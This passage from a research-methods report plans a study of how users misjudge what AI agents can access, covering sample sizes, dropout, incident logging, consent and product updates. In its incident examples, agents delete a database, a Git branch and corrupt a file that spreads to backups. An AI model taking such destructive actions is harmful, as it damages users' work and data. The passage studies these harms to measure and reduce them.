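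The researchers should record people's beliefs, which actions they approve, how long they spend on the work and how much of it they complete. An alarming disclosure could lower the miss rate by persuading people that the agent can do everything, and could reduce overreach by making them refuse nearly every request. A rise in false alarms, refusals of necessary actions or unfinished tasks would reveal these effects.

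### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the miss rate is 50% with the existing screens, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 40% with a new disclosure. Each person answers one item about something the agent can do. The researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). Then

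people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The expression in the second brackets measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 388, so the study needs about 390 people per group, or 780 for two groups.

Detecting smaller improvements requires far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 50% to 45%, a study would need about 1,560 people per group. With 40 people per group, roughly the size of the groups in Yan's experiment, the miss rate would have to fall from 50% to about 21% for the same chance of detection.

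Giving each person several items reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of items, because someone who misses one item is more likely to miss others. If each person answers ten items and the correlation between their answers is 0.3 (an invented but plausible value), the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Each group then needs about 390 × 3.7 / 10, or 145 people.

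People also drop out between surveys. Of the 399 people who qualified for the second survey by Balash and colleagues, 214 (54%) completed it. At that rate, a study with one item per person would need about 730 people per group at the start to have 390 at the follow-up. Recruiting more people keeps the sample large enough but doesn't remove the bias if, for example, the least interested participants leave.

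### Step 4: Follow users and record incidents

The researchers then follow participants for several months and record what goes wrong. They must measure beliefs before any incident, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. For example, a developer whose agent has deleted a database may sincerely say they always knew it could, even if they hadn't thought so before.

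Hindsight can also affect the researchers. Yan tried to limit this by describing each agent's action briefly and rating what it could have led to before coding what happened. Yan rated one agent's deletion of a Git branch as serious because it could have destroyed unsaved work, even though the user restored the branch from a remote copy. Yan notes that this order reduces the effect of hindsight but doesn't eliminate it, since the same person did both steps. A larger team could have one person remove the outcome from the account and another rate the action.

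Participants' reports will miss some incidents. In 16 of Yan's 30 episodes, people noticed the problem only after damage had occurred, and no one reported noticing it before the action began. One agent corrupted a file, and the corrupted version had spread to the user's backups by the time the user found out days later. The study should therefore combine regular questions with logs of the agent's actions and of changed files. The questions should allow open-ended answers. Salerno and colleagues removed a survey question about surprising agent behaviour after a trial run because its fixed answers felt too restrictive.

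Incidents are much rarer than wrong answers, so this step needs the most people. If 10% of users with a mistaken belief had an incident during the study, compared with 5% of other users, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to detect the difference with the same power. If the risks were 1% and 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 per group.

Even a large difference wouldn't show that mistaken beliefs caused the extra incidents, because people who hold them may also use more powerful agents. Comparing the randomly assigned disclosure groups helps with this problem. If a disclosure corrects beliefs and its group has fewer incidents, the disclosure probably prevented some. But it may have done so partly by making people more careful in general, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of beliefs or directly give the attributable fraction.

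The researchers will also discover dangers that participants don't know about. If they find a forgotten token that can delete a company's live database, they can't ethically wait six months to see whether it causes an incident. They should record the participant's belief, warn the participant immediately, and exclude them from the incident comparison from then on. The study would then underestimate the harm from the most dangerous false beliefs, but this is an acceptable limitation.

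### Consent and private records

The survey by Balash and colleagues is a good model for handling account records. They told participants in advance that a browser extension would read Google's page of linked apps. The extension processed the page on the participant's own computer, never had access to passwords or other account data, and labelled the results with random identifiers. Afterwards, the researchers instructed participants to remove it. According to the *Artifact Appendix* to their paper, the survey software, extension, data and analysis scripts are public and take about two hours to set up.

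An agent's access list is more sensitive than a list of apps. File names can identify clients or medical conditions, and a list of stored credentials would be valuable to a thief. The study software should send researchers only broad categories, such as "can read a password for a cloud service", and keep names and paths on the participant's machine. It should delete its working files as soon as possible, because the agent under study might be able to read them.

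Participants should be able to agree to some parts of the study and refuse others. *Vibe-GUIDE*, for example, obtained separate consent for recording the screen and sound. Mailboxes and shared folders contain information about people who never agreed to take part, so researchers should avoid collecting their contents. For work accounts, researchers need the employer's permission as well as the employee's.

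### When the product changes

A study that lasts several months will almost certainly overlap with product updates. Of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, 24 were new or had major updates to their agent features in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default way of approving actions in August 2026, which would have been a month into a study that began that July.

Suppose an agent can do eight things on the list and the user knows about six of them, a miss rate of 25%. An update then adds two abilities that the user doesn't hear about. The user now misses four of ten, or 40%. If the researchers still scored answers against the original list, they would report no change.

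Researchers should therefore repeat step 1 whenever they measure beliefs, note the product's version and the date, and score each answer against the access the agent had that day. Reporting results separately for the original items would show whether users forgot something or the agent gained new powers. Enrolling people in all the disclosure groups over the same period also helps, because an update will then reach every group at about the same time. Researchers could ask participants to postpone updates, but this might leave them without security fixes, and companies can change online services without asking anyone.
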